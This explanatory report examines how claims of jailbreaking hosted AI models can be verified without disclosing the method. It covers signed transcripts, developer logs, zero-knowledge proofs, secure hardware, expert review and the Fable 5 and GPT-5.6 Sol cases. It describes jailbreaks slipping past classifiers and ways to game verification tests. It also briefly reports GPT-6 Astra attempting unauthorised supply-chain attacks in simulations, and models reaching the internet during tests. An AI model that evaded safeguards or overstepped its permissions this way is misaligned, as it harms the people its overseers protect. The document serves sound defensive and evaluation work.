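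In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing that the user and the developer both sign a record of the user's whole account. The record would include alternative versions of a conversation and mark where the user had deleted one. This would make it harder to hide failed attempts, although a claimant could still make them from a second account. Xing and colleagues found that the security data added only 0.9 percent to storage in a realistic case. Both proposals are prototypes, and they need the developer's cooperation, which TLSNotary and DECO do not.

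### What the developer can read

These methods all hide the prompt from the witness, the verifier or the public, but not from the developer of a hosted model, whose server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can answer it. The developer can usually keep a copy.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says it will use the data only for safety purposes, including defending against new jailbreaks, and that it logs every time an employee views the data. A claimant who runs 20 prohibited requests through Fable 5 has therefore given Anthropic 20 examples of his method, even if no one there has noticed them.

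If the verifier publishes the model's answers, the developer can search its records for them and find the prompts that produced them. Even if the verifier releases only the score, a date and a model name narrow the search considerably, and the classifiers may already have flagged some of the attempts.

The same records can help the claimant, but Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. A claimant who may want the developer to confirm a test should send it the account name and test times, or ask it to preserve the records, before the 30 days are up.

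A developer may also fix the flaw during a test. If half the requests run before the fix and half after it, the final score describes neither version of the safeguards. The verifier should complete the test within hours, record the time of each attempt, and decide beforehand what to do if the developer suspends the account. A pass is evidence only about the product on that day, since the developer can change its classifiers at any time.

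A claimant who wants credit or a reward should publish a commitment and settle the terms before sending the first live request, because the developer may no longer need anything from him afterwards. He can keep his tests out of the developer's logs only by running a downloadable model on his own computer, but success there would not show that the jailbreak works on a hosted product protected by classifiers.

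## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

When a claimant tests a jailbreak on his own computer, nobody else sees the test. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let him convince others of the result without showing them the prompt or even the model's answer.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times.

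The game has the three properties that *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) uses to define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier. Anna can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, a dishonest prover will almost certainly fail. If the balls were the same colour, Anna would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times would be about one in a million.
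- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns only that the statement is true. The friend already knows when he swapped the balls, so Anna's answers tell him nothing else, and he still can't say which ball is red.

A video of the game would convince nobody else, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Many modern proofs replace the friend's coin tosses with numbers calculated from a hash of the prover's own data. The prover can't pick these numbers directly, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

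Such proofs can also show that a program ran correctly on a secret input. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, the proof shows that the prover knows two numbers that add up to it, without revealing whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone can think of two such numbers, so the proof is sound but useless. A jailbreak proof therefore needs a statement that is hard to satisfy without a jailbreak.

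### Proofs that software has a flaw

Security researchers began using these proofs for software flaws several years ago. DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, described a team that proved it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Proofs in that early work took 23 to 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete set of tools for such proofs and applies them to a public series of hacking exercises about a lock controlled by a small, common processor. Each proof shows that the prover knows an input that makes the lock's software call its unlock function within a stated number of processor cycles. The verifier needs the compiled program but not its source code.

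Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) worked with larger programs in *Cheesecloth*. They proved that old versions of two image and video tools could write data outside the memory set aside for it. They also proved that an old version of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, leaked private data through the Heartbleed flaw.

| Program | Steps proved | Time to prove | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
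| Lock exercise "New Orleans" | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 295 MB |
| Lock exercise "Vladivostok" | 50,823 | 7.6 minutes | 6 GB |
| GRIT (images) | 5,000 | 3.7 minutes | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (video) | 79,000 | 1.4 hours | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36.8 hours | 460 GB |

The first two rows come from Green and colleagues and the others from Cuéllar and colleagues. The two teams used different computers and methods, so only the trend within each team's results means much. The times in the last three rows include the verifier's work as well as the prover's, because the two had to exchange messages throughout. Like Anna's game, this exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, but Green and colleagues produced files that anyone could check.

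Cuéllar and colleagues used flaws that were already public and fixed, and Green and colleagues used training exercises, so neither team revealed a new flaw. But Green and colleagues suggested how a bounty programme could use the technique. The finder would submit a proof, then hand over the attack only after the sponsor had put an agreed reward in escrow. This would solve much of Arrow's problem, since the buyer would know that the attack worked before seeing it.

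The proofs revealed a little about the attacks. Both teams disclosed a limit on how many steps the attack took, and the OpenSSL proof also disclosed an upper bound on the length of the malicious request. The verifier also had to understand the statement being proved. For OpenSSL, Cuéllar and colleagues labeled the code to show which data was private and where data left the program, and a verifier who didn't check those labels wouldn't know what the proof meant.

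Zero-knowledge proofs work well for software flaws because the verifier can have the exact program and success is easy to define. With a jailbreak of a hosted model, the verifier usually doesn't have the model, and success is usually harder to define.

### Google's proof about breaking encryption

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) used a zero-knowledge proof for an unpublished attack. The team, led by Google Quantum AI, had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, with fewer computing resources. They wanted this cryptography replaced soon, but feared that publishing the quantum circuits (detailed instructions for the attack) would help criminals. They also worried that an unsupported estimate could cause needless panic about cryptocurrencies.

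The proof covers the most expensive part of the attack, an operation called point addition. For one of two circuits, the team proved that they had a circuit with a particular SHA-256 hash that:

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory;
- performs at most 2.7 million of the operations that are most expensive on such a machine;
- gives the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

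The test inputs came from a hash of the circuit, so the team could not choose easy ones. A dishonest prover could still make a trivial change to a bad circuit, get new inputs and try again, but the number of tests makes this practically certain to fail. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs has at most a 0.99^9,024 chance, or about 1 in 2^130, of passing all 9,024 tests on any one try.

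Readers have to do some ordinary arithmetic to get from this operation to the whole attack. The attack needs 28 point additions, each with some extra table lookups:

(2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) × 28 ≈ 81 million expensive operations

This is within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues claimed. Their best-known estimate, that an early quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes, also depends on assumptions the proof does not cover, about hardware that nobody has built.

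About two weeks after Google published its proof, Trail of Bits forged one with a better result, using bugs in the program that counted the circuit's operations and no new knowledge of quantum computing. The program didn't check that the operation codes in the secret file were valid, and certain invalid codes made it perform a resource-intensive operation without counting it. Another bug let the circuit erase information in a way that no real quantum circuit can. The forged proof reported 1,164 qubits and no resource-intensive operations, although the circuit contained nearly 6 million of them.

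Google's original checking software accepted the forgery, and nothing in the forged proof distinguished it from a genuine one. Google fixed the bugs and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected. But a prover who knew about the bugs could have deceived anyone who checked only the first version, so those readers were relying on Google's honesty.

The underlying proof software can also have bugs. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* reports a separate flaw in SP1, the system Google used, that let a malicious user prove false statements. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's program only because Google had published the code, so a claimant who keeps a jailbreak secret should still publish the program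 that checks it.

### What a jailbreak proof would have to state

The simplest statement would be:

"I know a prompt x such that model M with safeguards S returns y, and judge J marks y as prohibited."

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) similarly describes an attack as a search for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen response from a set of unsafe ones. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the search had succeeded without revealing the prompt, x. It could also hide the response, y, which would be useful if y contained instructions for a weapon.

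Green and colleagues warn that a proof of the wrong statement can pass every check and still be meaningless. This simple statement has that problem because a claimant could satisfy it by pasting a dangerous text into x and having the model repeat it, or by getting lucky once.

A better statement would separate the method from the requests:

"I know a method T with the published hash c. For at least k of the n requests q1 to qn, model M with safeguards S answers T(q) with y, and judge J marks y as a correct and prohibited answer to q."

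T could be a block of text with a gap for the request, or a short program that rewrites the request. The claimant would publish c, a commitment to T, before the verifier drew the requests, so he could not tailor T to them. A limit on T's length would stop him from filling it with answers to every likely question.

Unlike a blind test, the proof would show that he used the same T for every request. It could not cover jailbreaks that depend on a person responding to the model's replies, unless he could turn that person's judgement into a program.

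### Random answers

Language models usually generate each word partly at random. If the statement being proved doesn't specify the source of the random numbers, the claimant can pick ones that lead to a prohibited answer. The proof would then show only that the model could give this answer, perhaps once in a million attempts.

Green and colleagues faced the same difficulty with software that uses random numbers as a defence. They had the prover commit to his input before the verifier supplied the random seed. This also works for jailbreaks, but it requires a live verifier. Anyone who reads the proof later has to trust that the verifier did not reveal the seed in advance.

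The claimant could instead take both the random numbers and the choice of requests from a hash of T, as Google did with its test inputs. But a short test would not be safe, because he could change a comma in T to get a new test and repeat this in private until he passed. A jailbreak that works half the time has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing the 20-request blind test, which allows one failure. But he could abandon each test at the second failure, after about four answers on average, so he would need roughly 200,000 answers. A small model on his own computer could generate that many.

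The test would have to be much longer to make such retries as hopeless as they were for Google. Ruling out a true success rate of 75 percent or less would take 309 successes in a row, because 0.75^309 is about 1 in 2^128. A jailbreak that fails on one request in ten would need a test of roughly 1,200 requests. With a live verifier, 20 requests can be enough.

### An unreliable judge

The judge has to be a computer program, because a zero-knowledge proof can't cover a chemist's assessment of the answer. The proof would show that the program marked the answer as prohibited, but not that the program was right. Automated judges make many mistakes on ordinary tests, and here the claimant would have a reason to look for them. If the judge J is public, the claimant can search for prompts that produce harmless nonsense that J marks as prohibited, and nobody would notice because the answer y is hidden.

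The harmless substitute questions suggested for blind tests avoid much of this, because J only has to compare each answer with a key. Proving that comparison also takes much less computation than proving a second language model's run.

The prover could also publish a commitment to each answer as part of the proof and show a few randomly chosen answers to an expert, who could judge them without seeing the prompts.

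### The cost of proving a model's answer

To prove that a model gave an answer, the prover has to prove the calculations behind it. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) performs about two billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it processes. The whole OpenSSL proof covered 1.3 million steps. General-purpose tools have improved since then, and Google's proof covered billions, but an answer of several hundred words from even a small model would need hundreds of times more steps than Google's proof.

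Researchers have therefore built proof systems specifically for language models. zkLLM, from 2024, was an early attempt to cover a model's whole calculation. The model's owner commits to the parameters and then proves that the answer came from them, as described in *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025). In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues report producing proofs for GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, up to 279 times faster than an earlier system.

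GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters. Today's leading models are certainly much larger, though their developers do not publish the sizes. The computation needed for a proof also grows with the length of the text, which matters for jailbreaks that use long prompts or many messages. Each classifier needs its own proof, and so does the judge if it is a language model. A test of 1,200 requests would require all of these proofs 1,200 times.

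*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately. According to the paper, most of the difficulty comes from a few steps that are not simple additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The proofs grow only slowly as the calculation gets larger, which helps the verifier more than the prover.

### Who could produce the proof

If anyone can download the model, the claimant could produce the proof himself. M and any downloadable safeguards are public, so a verifier can hash them and check that the proof refers to those hashes. This looks possible with existing tools if the model is small enough, though it would take specialist knowledge.

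The claimant doesn't have a closed model's weights or classifiers, so only the developer could prove how they produced the answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service in which the provider publishes a hash of its secret weights and sends a proof with every answer. If a developer did this, a claimant could build a second proof on top of the first, showing that he held a valid proof from the developer for some hidden prompt and that J had marked the answer as prohibited.

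This service would have to include the classifiers as well as the model, or the first proof would leave out the safeguards the jailbreak supposedly defeated. Producing proofs for every customer would also be expensive, and developers have little reason to pay for proofs that outsiders could use to embarrass them.

A claimant could avoid proving the model's calculations by using a system such as DECO to authenticate a session with the developer's server, then proving in zero knowledge that the judge, J, marks the hidden answer as prohibited. He would have to prove only the judge's calculation, and that proof would take little computation if the judge used an answer key. Everyone else would have to trust the witness to the session, and the developer could still read the prompt in its logs.

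No known published work uses a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim to have jailbroken a deployed model. The closest precedents are proofs about software, where the provers could run the whole program themselves.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor calculates a hash of the program loaded there and signs it with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program is running.

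*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this hardware to test AI models without exposing either the test data or the model. For a jailbreak, the process could work like this:

1. The claimant, the developer and the verifier agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The developer loads the model and its classifiers in encrypted form. For an open model, anyone can do this.
3. The claimant checks the attestation, then sends his method encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it.
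4. The verifier sends the test requests and the rule for judging answers in the same way.
5. The program runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model, the method and the requests, and erases everything else.

Running the test on secure hardware would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor only has to run the model and sign the result. It could therefore handle larger models, longer conversations and more requests. The program could also generate its own random numbers after the claimant submitted his method, so a live verifier would not have to supply them. A limit of one run would stop the claimant from retrying until he passed.

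The arrangement could hide the method from the developer of a closed model, which none of the techniques for testing a hosted service can do. A developer that could run the method repeatedly against different classifiers might work out roughly how it operates from the scores, but the same limit on runs would protect the claimant against this.

In exchange, everyone has to trust the chip maker, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. If the manufacturer's signing keys leak, or the processor has a flaw, someone could sign a false score or read the hidden prompt. The paper cites BadRAM, an attack on trusted execution environments that makes two memory addresses point to the same place. Whoever has physical access to the machine is best placed to attack its memory, so neither the claimant nor the developer should host it.

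An attestation also shows only which program ran. If the test program has a bug like the ones in Google's counter, the hardware will still sign the wrong score.

### Whether the tested model is the real one

With a closed model, both techniques depend on the developer to supply the version that customers use. A hash can show that the developer used the same weights throughout a test, but not that customers get those weights. A developer could load a version with stricter classifiers, and the jailbreak would fail. The verifier could check for this by sending the same borderline requests to the sealed copy and to the public service and comparing how often each refuses. Small differences would be hard to detect, since answers to the same request vary.

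The developer could also test an incomplete copy by mistake. A hosted product may send some requests to a different model or apply extra checks to certain accounts, and the test copy may leave these out. A single sealed test also can't reproduce account monitoring that happens days later. A score from secure hardware would therefore apply to the model and classifiers the developer loaded, which may be a little easier or harder to jailbreak than the service its customers use.

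The main obstacle is getting the developer to cooperate. Secure hardware would let a developer settle a dispute without learning the method, but most developers would rather learn it so they can fix the flaw. There is no known published case of a developer agreeing to test a jailbreak this way.

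## Private review by a trusted third party

A human reviewer can do much of what a zero-knowledge proof or a sealed processor would do, and needs only the prompts and an account on the model. The public believes the claim because someone competent has tested the method in confidence.

A reviewer who sees the method can settle questions that a blind test leaves open, such as whether the claimant pasted the answer into the prompt, and whether they used one technique throughout or improvised a new one for each request. But outsiders have to trust that the reviewer is honest, knows the subject, and wasn't fooled by the claimant.

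The value of a verdict depends on how often the reviewer would confirm a false claim. In the earlier illustration, 18 of 42 announcements were true, so a reader could be 43 percent confident in an announcement alone. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. He will confirm about 16 true claims and one false one, which raises confidence in a confirmed claim to 93 percent. If he is a friend of the claimant and would confirm 60 percent of the false claims instead, confidence rises only to 53 percent.

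### What a useful verdict contains

A reviewer who announces only that he has "confirmed" a jailbreak could mean almost anything.

| What the reviewer should report | What "confirmed" might mean otherwise |
|---|---|
| What he saw: the full prompts, the answers or only a demonstration | He watched the claimant's screen for ten minutes |
| Whether he ran the method himself, and on whose account | He read some transcripts and found them plausible |
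| The model version, the date, the route of access and the safeguards running | It worked on last month's version, or with the classifiers off |
| The number of requests, attempts and successes, and who judged the answers | It worked once |
| Who chose him, who paid him and what other ties he has | He is the claimant's business partner |
| What he agreed not to disclose, and who could change his text | He had doubts, but his contract kept them out |

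The reviewer can write a verdict without describing the method. A good verdict might read: "We received the full prompts and ran them from our own account on the public version of the model on March 3. The model gave correct, prohibited answers to 41 of the 60 requests we chose, with one attempt at each. The claimant paid our standard fee in advance and could not change our conclusions."

The reviewer should also include the hash of the file they examined, so readers can check it against any method the claimant publishes later.

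### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses of the computers that host them. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to the wrong computer. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts that Kaminsky found it by accident while working on a better way to stream videos.

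Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released fixes together in early July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed but kept the details for a conference in early August, which gave people about a month to install the fixes. According to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*, competitors and bystanders called him a liar, and he responded by privately giving some critics details of the flaw. The most vocal of them, Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, publicly retracted his criticism the same day. His retraction was stronger evidence than a friend's endorsement would have been, because he had to admit he had been wrong.

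Other people could judge the claim by what the suppliers did. David Dagon, a DNS researcher at Georgia Tech who knew the details, pointed out that the world's DNS suppliers were unlikely to have released fixes together for no reason. A developer's response to a jailbreak is much harder to observe, because the developer can change the classifiers around a hosted model without telling anyone.

A journalist at InternetNews consulted the organisation that maintains BIND, a widely used DNS program, and the chief technology officer of VeriSign, which runs .com and .net. The BIND maintainers told him the flaw was serious, but he still wasn't certain it was worse than some other flaws. The experts had convinced people that the flaw was real more easily than they had established how severe it was.

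The secret lasted about two weeks. On July 21 Halvar Flake, who ran the security company Zynamics, posted a guess about the flaw on his blog. eWeek reports that Matasano, which knew the details, then published a post confirming that Flake was right. Matasano removed the post and Ptacek apologised the same day, but people could still find a copy through Google.

Until Matasano's post, readers of Flake's blog couldn't be sure he was right. A reviewer can therefore give away a method just by confirming someone else's guess. Denying wrong guesses is risky too, because people will notice when the denials stop. The safest policy is not to comment on any guesses and to share the method with as few colleagues as possible.

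Even a silent reviewer can't protect a secret forever. In *Black Ops 2008*, the slides for a later talk, Kaminsky (2008) wrote that the first outsider to find the DNS flaw needed about two days. Outsiders could study the suppliers' fixes for clues. Attackers can't examine a hosted model's classifiers in the same way, but a verdict that names the type of jailbreak would still give them somewhere to start.

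### CTS Labs and the AMD flaws

On March 13, 2018, a little-known Israeli company called CTS Labs announced four groups of security flaws in AMD processors. It had given AMD 24 hours' notice, compared with the typical 90 days, according to *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice* (Cutress, 2018). CTS Labs withheld the technical details from the public. Tom's Hardware called this a "catch-22 of credibility", since journalists couldn't examine the findings and the company had no track record.

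CTS Labs had, however, hired Trail of Bits to check its work. *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (Trail of Bits, 2018) includes much of the information a reviewer should report. CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits its standard consulting rates and supplied documentation and demonstration code, but Trail of Bits took no part in the research or the announcement. Trail of Bits confirmed that the code worked as described on the hardware it tested, and left AMD to assess the full impact. It did not list the hardware or report how often the code worked. The success rate matters less for a software flaw than for a jailbreak, because the code usually behaves in much the same way each time.

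The security company Tenable wrote that the whole claim would have been difficult to take seriously without this review. The review turned out to be right. About a week after the announcement, Schneier (2018) added an update to *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits* saying that AMD had agreed all four groups of flaws were real and was working on fixes.

The announcement was much less defensible. CTS Labs (2018) wrote of "manufacturer backdoors" that could put organisations at "significantly increased risk of cyber-attacks", but Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk for most users. An attacker would already need administrator access to the computer, and even with the full details, building usable tools would take more effort than most attackers could manage. SecurityWeek quoted another researcher, Arrigo Triulzi, calling the report "over-hyped beyond belief".

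CTS Labs also appeared to have a financial motive. SecurityWeek reported criticism that it had apparently tried to profit from a fall in AMD's share price by shorting the stock. AMD complained that CTS Labs had gone to the press without giving it reasonable time to investigate, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*. Trail of Bits had recommended disclosing the flaws through a CERT, an organisation that coordinates such reports, but could not control what its client did.

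A bad motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the code works. A reviewer who confirms that the code works is also not endorsing the press release. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) kept these judgements separate. CTS Labs had asked Check Point to verify the flaws, but did not pay it. Check Point called the way CTS Labs had published the flaws "very irresponsible", but thought the findings could raise issues worth discussing if they proved correct.

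Claimants may also overstate a reviewer's verdict. In AnandTech's *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, a CTS Labs executive said Trail of Bits had "verified every single claim". Trail of Bits had verified the demonstration code but declined to give a final view of its impact. Its chief executive publicly confirmed the flaws on the day of the announcement, but the company gave its fuller account two days later, after the alarming version had spread. A reviewer can reduce this risk by requiring the claimant to publish the full verdict with the announcement.

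### Who could review a jailbreak

A reviewer needs to understand both AI safeguards and the dangerous subject the jailbreak involves, and few people understand both. The main candidates include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws.

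| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Access | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its safeguards best | Has a commercial interest in a mild verdict | Complete, including request logs | Full, but it may prefer silence |
| UK AISI | Has specialists who find jailbreaks themselves | Public body, but relies on developers' cooperation | Sometimes extensive, before release | Publishes under its own name |
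| US CAISI | Evaluates advanced models for the government | Public body whose government also promotes the US industry | Depends largely on agreements with developers | Publishes some evaluations, including joint work with AISI |
| FAR.AI | Runs large automated tests | Nonprofit that also promotes its own safety standard | Enough to run several hundred thousand prompts | Publishes results and holds some attacks back |
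| CERT/CC | Experienced with software flaws, less so with weapons advice | Has little stake in either side | Mostly what the finder and developer supply | Publishes advisories |
| A lone expert | Varies | Varies, and the claimant often chooses him | Usually an ordinary account | Free to publish unless a contract forbids it |

The developer can usually reach the most accurate verdict, but the public has the most reason to doubt a developer that plays the problem down. Outside reviewers with more access are often less independent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", so either company could in principle end the arrangement after a verdict it disliked.

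AISI nevertheless publishes unwelcome findings. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), published with a full technical report, found that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had tested Astra before its release. The finding concerned the model's own behaviour, not a jailbreak, but it shows that AISI can criticise a developer that gives it access.

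FAR.AI needs less cooperation because it can run the same attacks on every company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announced a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", a set of defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI wants other developers to adopt the standard, and evidence of weak safeguards helps its case. Readers should know about this interest, though it is much weaker than a bet against a company's stock.

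A respected individual can act faster than an institution and may be the only person outside a dispute who has read the evidence. During the Fable 5 dispute, for example, the blogger Willison (2026) relied on the security expert Katie Moussouris for an account of the unpublished report. However, if an expert working alone makes a mistake, there may be no colleague to notice it.

### AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

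AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before OpenAI publicly released the model on July 9, 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the result comes from one paragraph in the model's system card, OpenAI's description of its safety tests. As of late November, AISI's list of posts included no posts about these jailbreaks.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing it had done by launch. Some let the model complete long tasks on its own, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks that exploit them. AISI often developed the jailbreaks within hours. They appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact on public benchmarks, which suggests a small "jailbreak tax" (the ability a model loses when jailbroken).

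AISI also had information that a real attacker would lack. It could read the policy's exact wording and the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would probably need longer, but neither organisation has estimated how much longer.

OpenAI tried to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* mentions that AISI found the jailbreaks within hours and that OpenAI says it addressed them before release, but leaves out AISI's warning. Someone who read only this summary could easily think the problem was solved.

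AISI found the jailbreaks itself, so it was the claimant in this case, and OpenAI was in the best position to check them. OpenAI published the finding about its own product, so it is very hard to doubt that the jailbreaks existed.

Readers have to take much more on trust about how well the jailbreaks worked, because OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, the success rate, the number of attempts allowed, or the threshold AISI used to call a jailbreak "universal". OpenAI says that attacks by four private testing firms had to produce prohibited output on multiple examples, but it does not say whether AISI used the same rule.

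The system card is more precise about OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6 percent without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 percent of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Similar figures for AISI's jailbreaks would have shown how much the fixes achieved without revealing the prompts.

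OpenAI also doesn't report that AISI retested the final safeguards and found the jailbreaks blocked. AISI was more explicit about the lack of verification in its earlier work on GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model in six hours but could not verify OpenAI's final fix.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July tests, but this does not contradict AISI's finding. FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI's fixes and used attacks that did not adapt to the model's responses, whereas AISI could adjust each attempt based on what the classifiers had just flagged. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August without changing its name, so neither result necessarily applies to the current model, and a verdict should include a date as well as the model name.

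### Conflicts of interest and missing verdicts

Trail of Bits showed that a reviewer paid by the claimant can still be accurate. Payment is a bigger problem if the reviewer earns more for a favourable verdict or hopes for repeat business. The claimant should therefore pay the whole fee before the review starts, and preferably let someone else choose the reviewer from a list of qualified people.

The choice of reviewer matters because a claimant can keep asking reviewers until one agrees with him, just as he could keep retaking a blind test. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 5 percent of false claims and their mistakes are independent, a bluffer who approaches eight of them has about a 34 percent chance of at least one confirmation. If every claimant in the earlier illustration did this and published only the favourable verdict, a reader's confidence in a confirmed claim would fall from 93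 to 69 percent, even though the reviewers were as careful as before.

Registering each review in advance would show readers when a verdict is missing. The reviewer and the claimant would publish a short notice before the reviewer sees the method. It would give both names, the claim, the hash of the method, the test plan and a date for the verdict. Readers could then count a missing verdict against the claim unless the reviewer explained the delay. Reviewers should keep the register, because a claimant could leave out reviews that went badly.

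The reviewer also needs a written right to publish a negative result. Without one, a non-disclosure agreement meant to protect the prompts could also keep the result secret. Developers' agreements with testers can have the same effect. According to the Center for AI Safety, Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of AI developers. The law may make outside access less dependent on a company's goodwill, but an annual audit would be too slow to settle a claim about the classifiers currently in use.

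Two reviewers are much harder to fool than one. If each wrongly confirms 5 percent of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false claim in 400. But some true claims will also fail if both reviewers must confirm them. If each reviewer recognises 90 percent of true claims, both will recognise only 81 percent, so a split decision shouldn't count as a refutation. Both reviewers should publish their results and explain where they disagree.

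Two reviewers' mistakes will not be independent if both use the same unreliable AI judge or watch the same staged demonstration. Each reviewer should choose fresh requests, use a separate account and finish writing their verdict before seeing the other's. It would also help if the reviewers had different interests, for instance with one chosen by the claimant and the other by the developer.

A second reviewer also doubles the number of places the method can leak from, and even specialist institutions have had security failures. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security company that had intended its test to be isolated. These incidents did not expose anyone's secret jailbreak, but AISI has since changed the security of its testing systems and acknowledges that more work remains. A claimant should therefore ask where a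 reviewer will store the prompts, who can read them and when the reviewer will delete them.

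## The Fable 5 dispute over how severe a bypass was

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a confidential report about a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its severity, meaning how much it helped an attacker beyond what other tools already offered.

### From release to redeployment

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for selected partners. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to a model. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

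Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several security flaws in software and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report is unpublished, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's description and on people who have read the report, such as the security expert Katie Moussouris. The report is separate from Pliny's claim, made the same week, to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

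The government issued its directive on June 12, three days after the release. It required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. On June 26 the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after a 19-day absence.

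By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

### What the parties agreed on

Anthropic concedes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Fable 5 then identified vulnerabilities and wrote exploit code for one of them. These admissions are strong evidence because a developer has an incentive to deny such things. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a flaw, since it has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also develops competing models.

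The disagreement was over whether the bypass gave anyone a dangerous new capability. Anthropic says it did not and describes the result as a borderline case within Fable 5's safety margin (the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution). In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work.

The dispute was also about wording. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* noted that Anthropic was replacing "jailbreak" with the softer "bypass". Amazon's technique was a jailbreak in the usual sense because it made a safeguard fail, but that alone does very little to show how severe it was.

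### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence is a test of whether other models could do the same things. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also asked models to produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight it names succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

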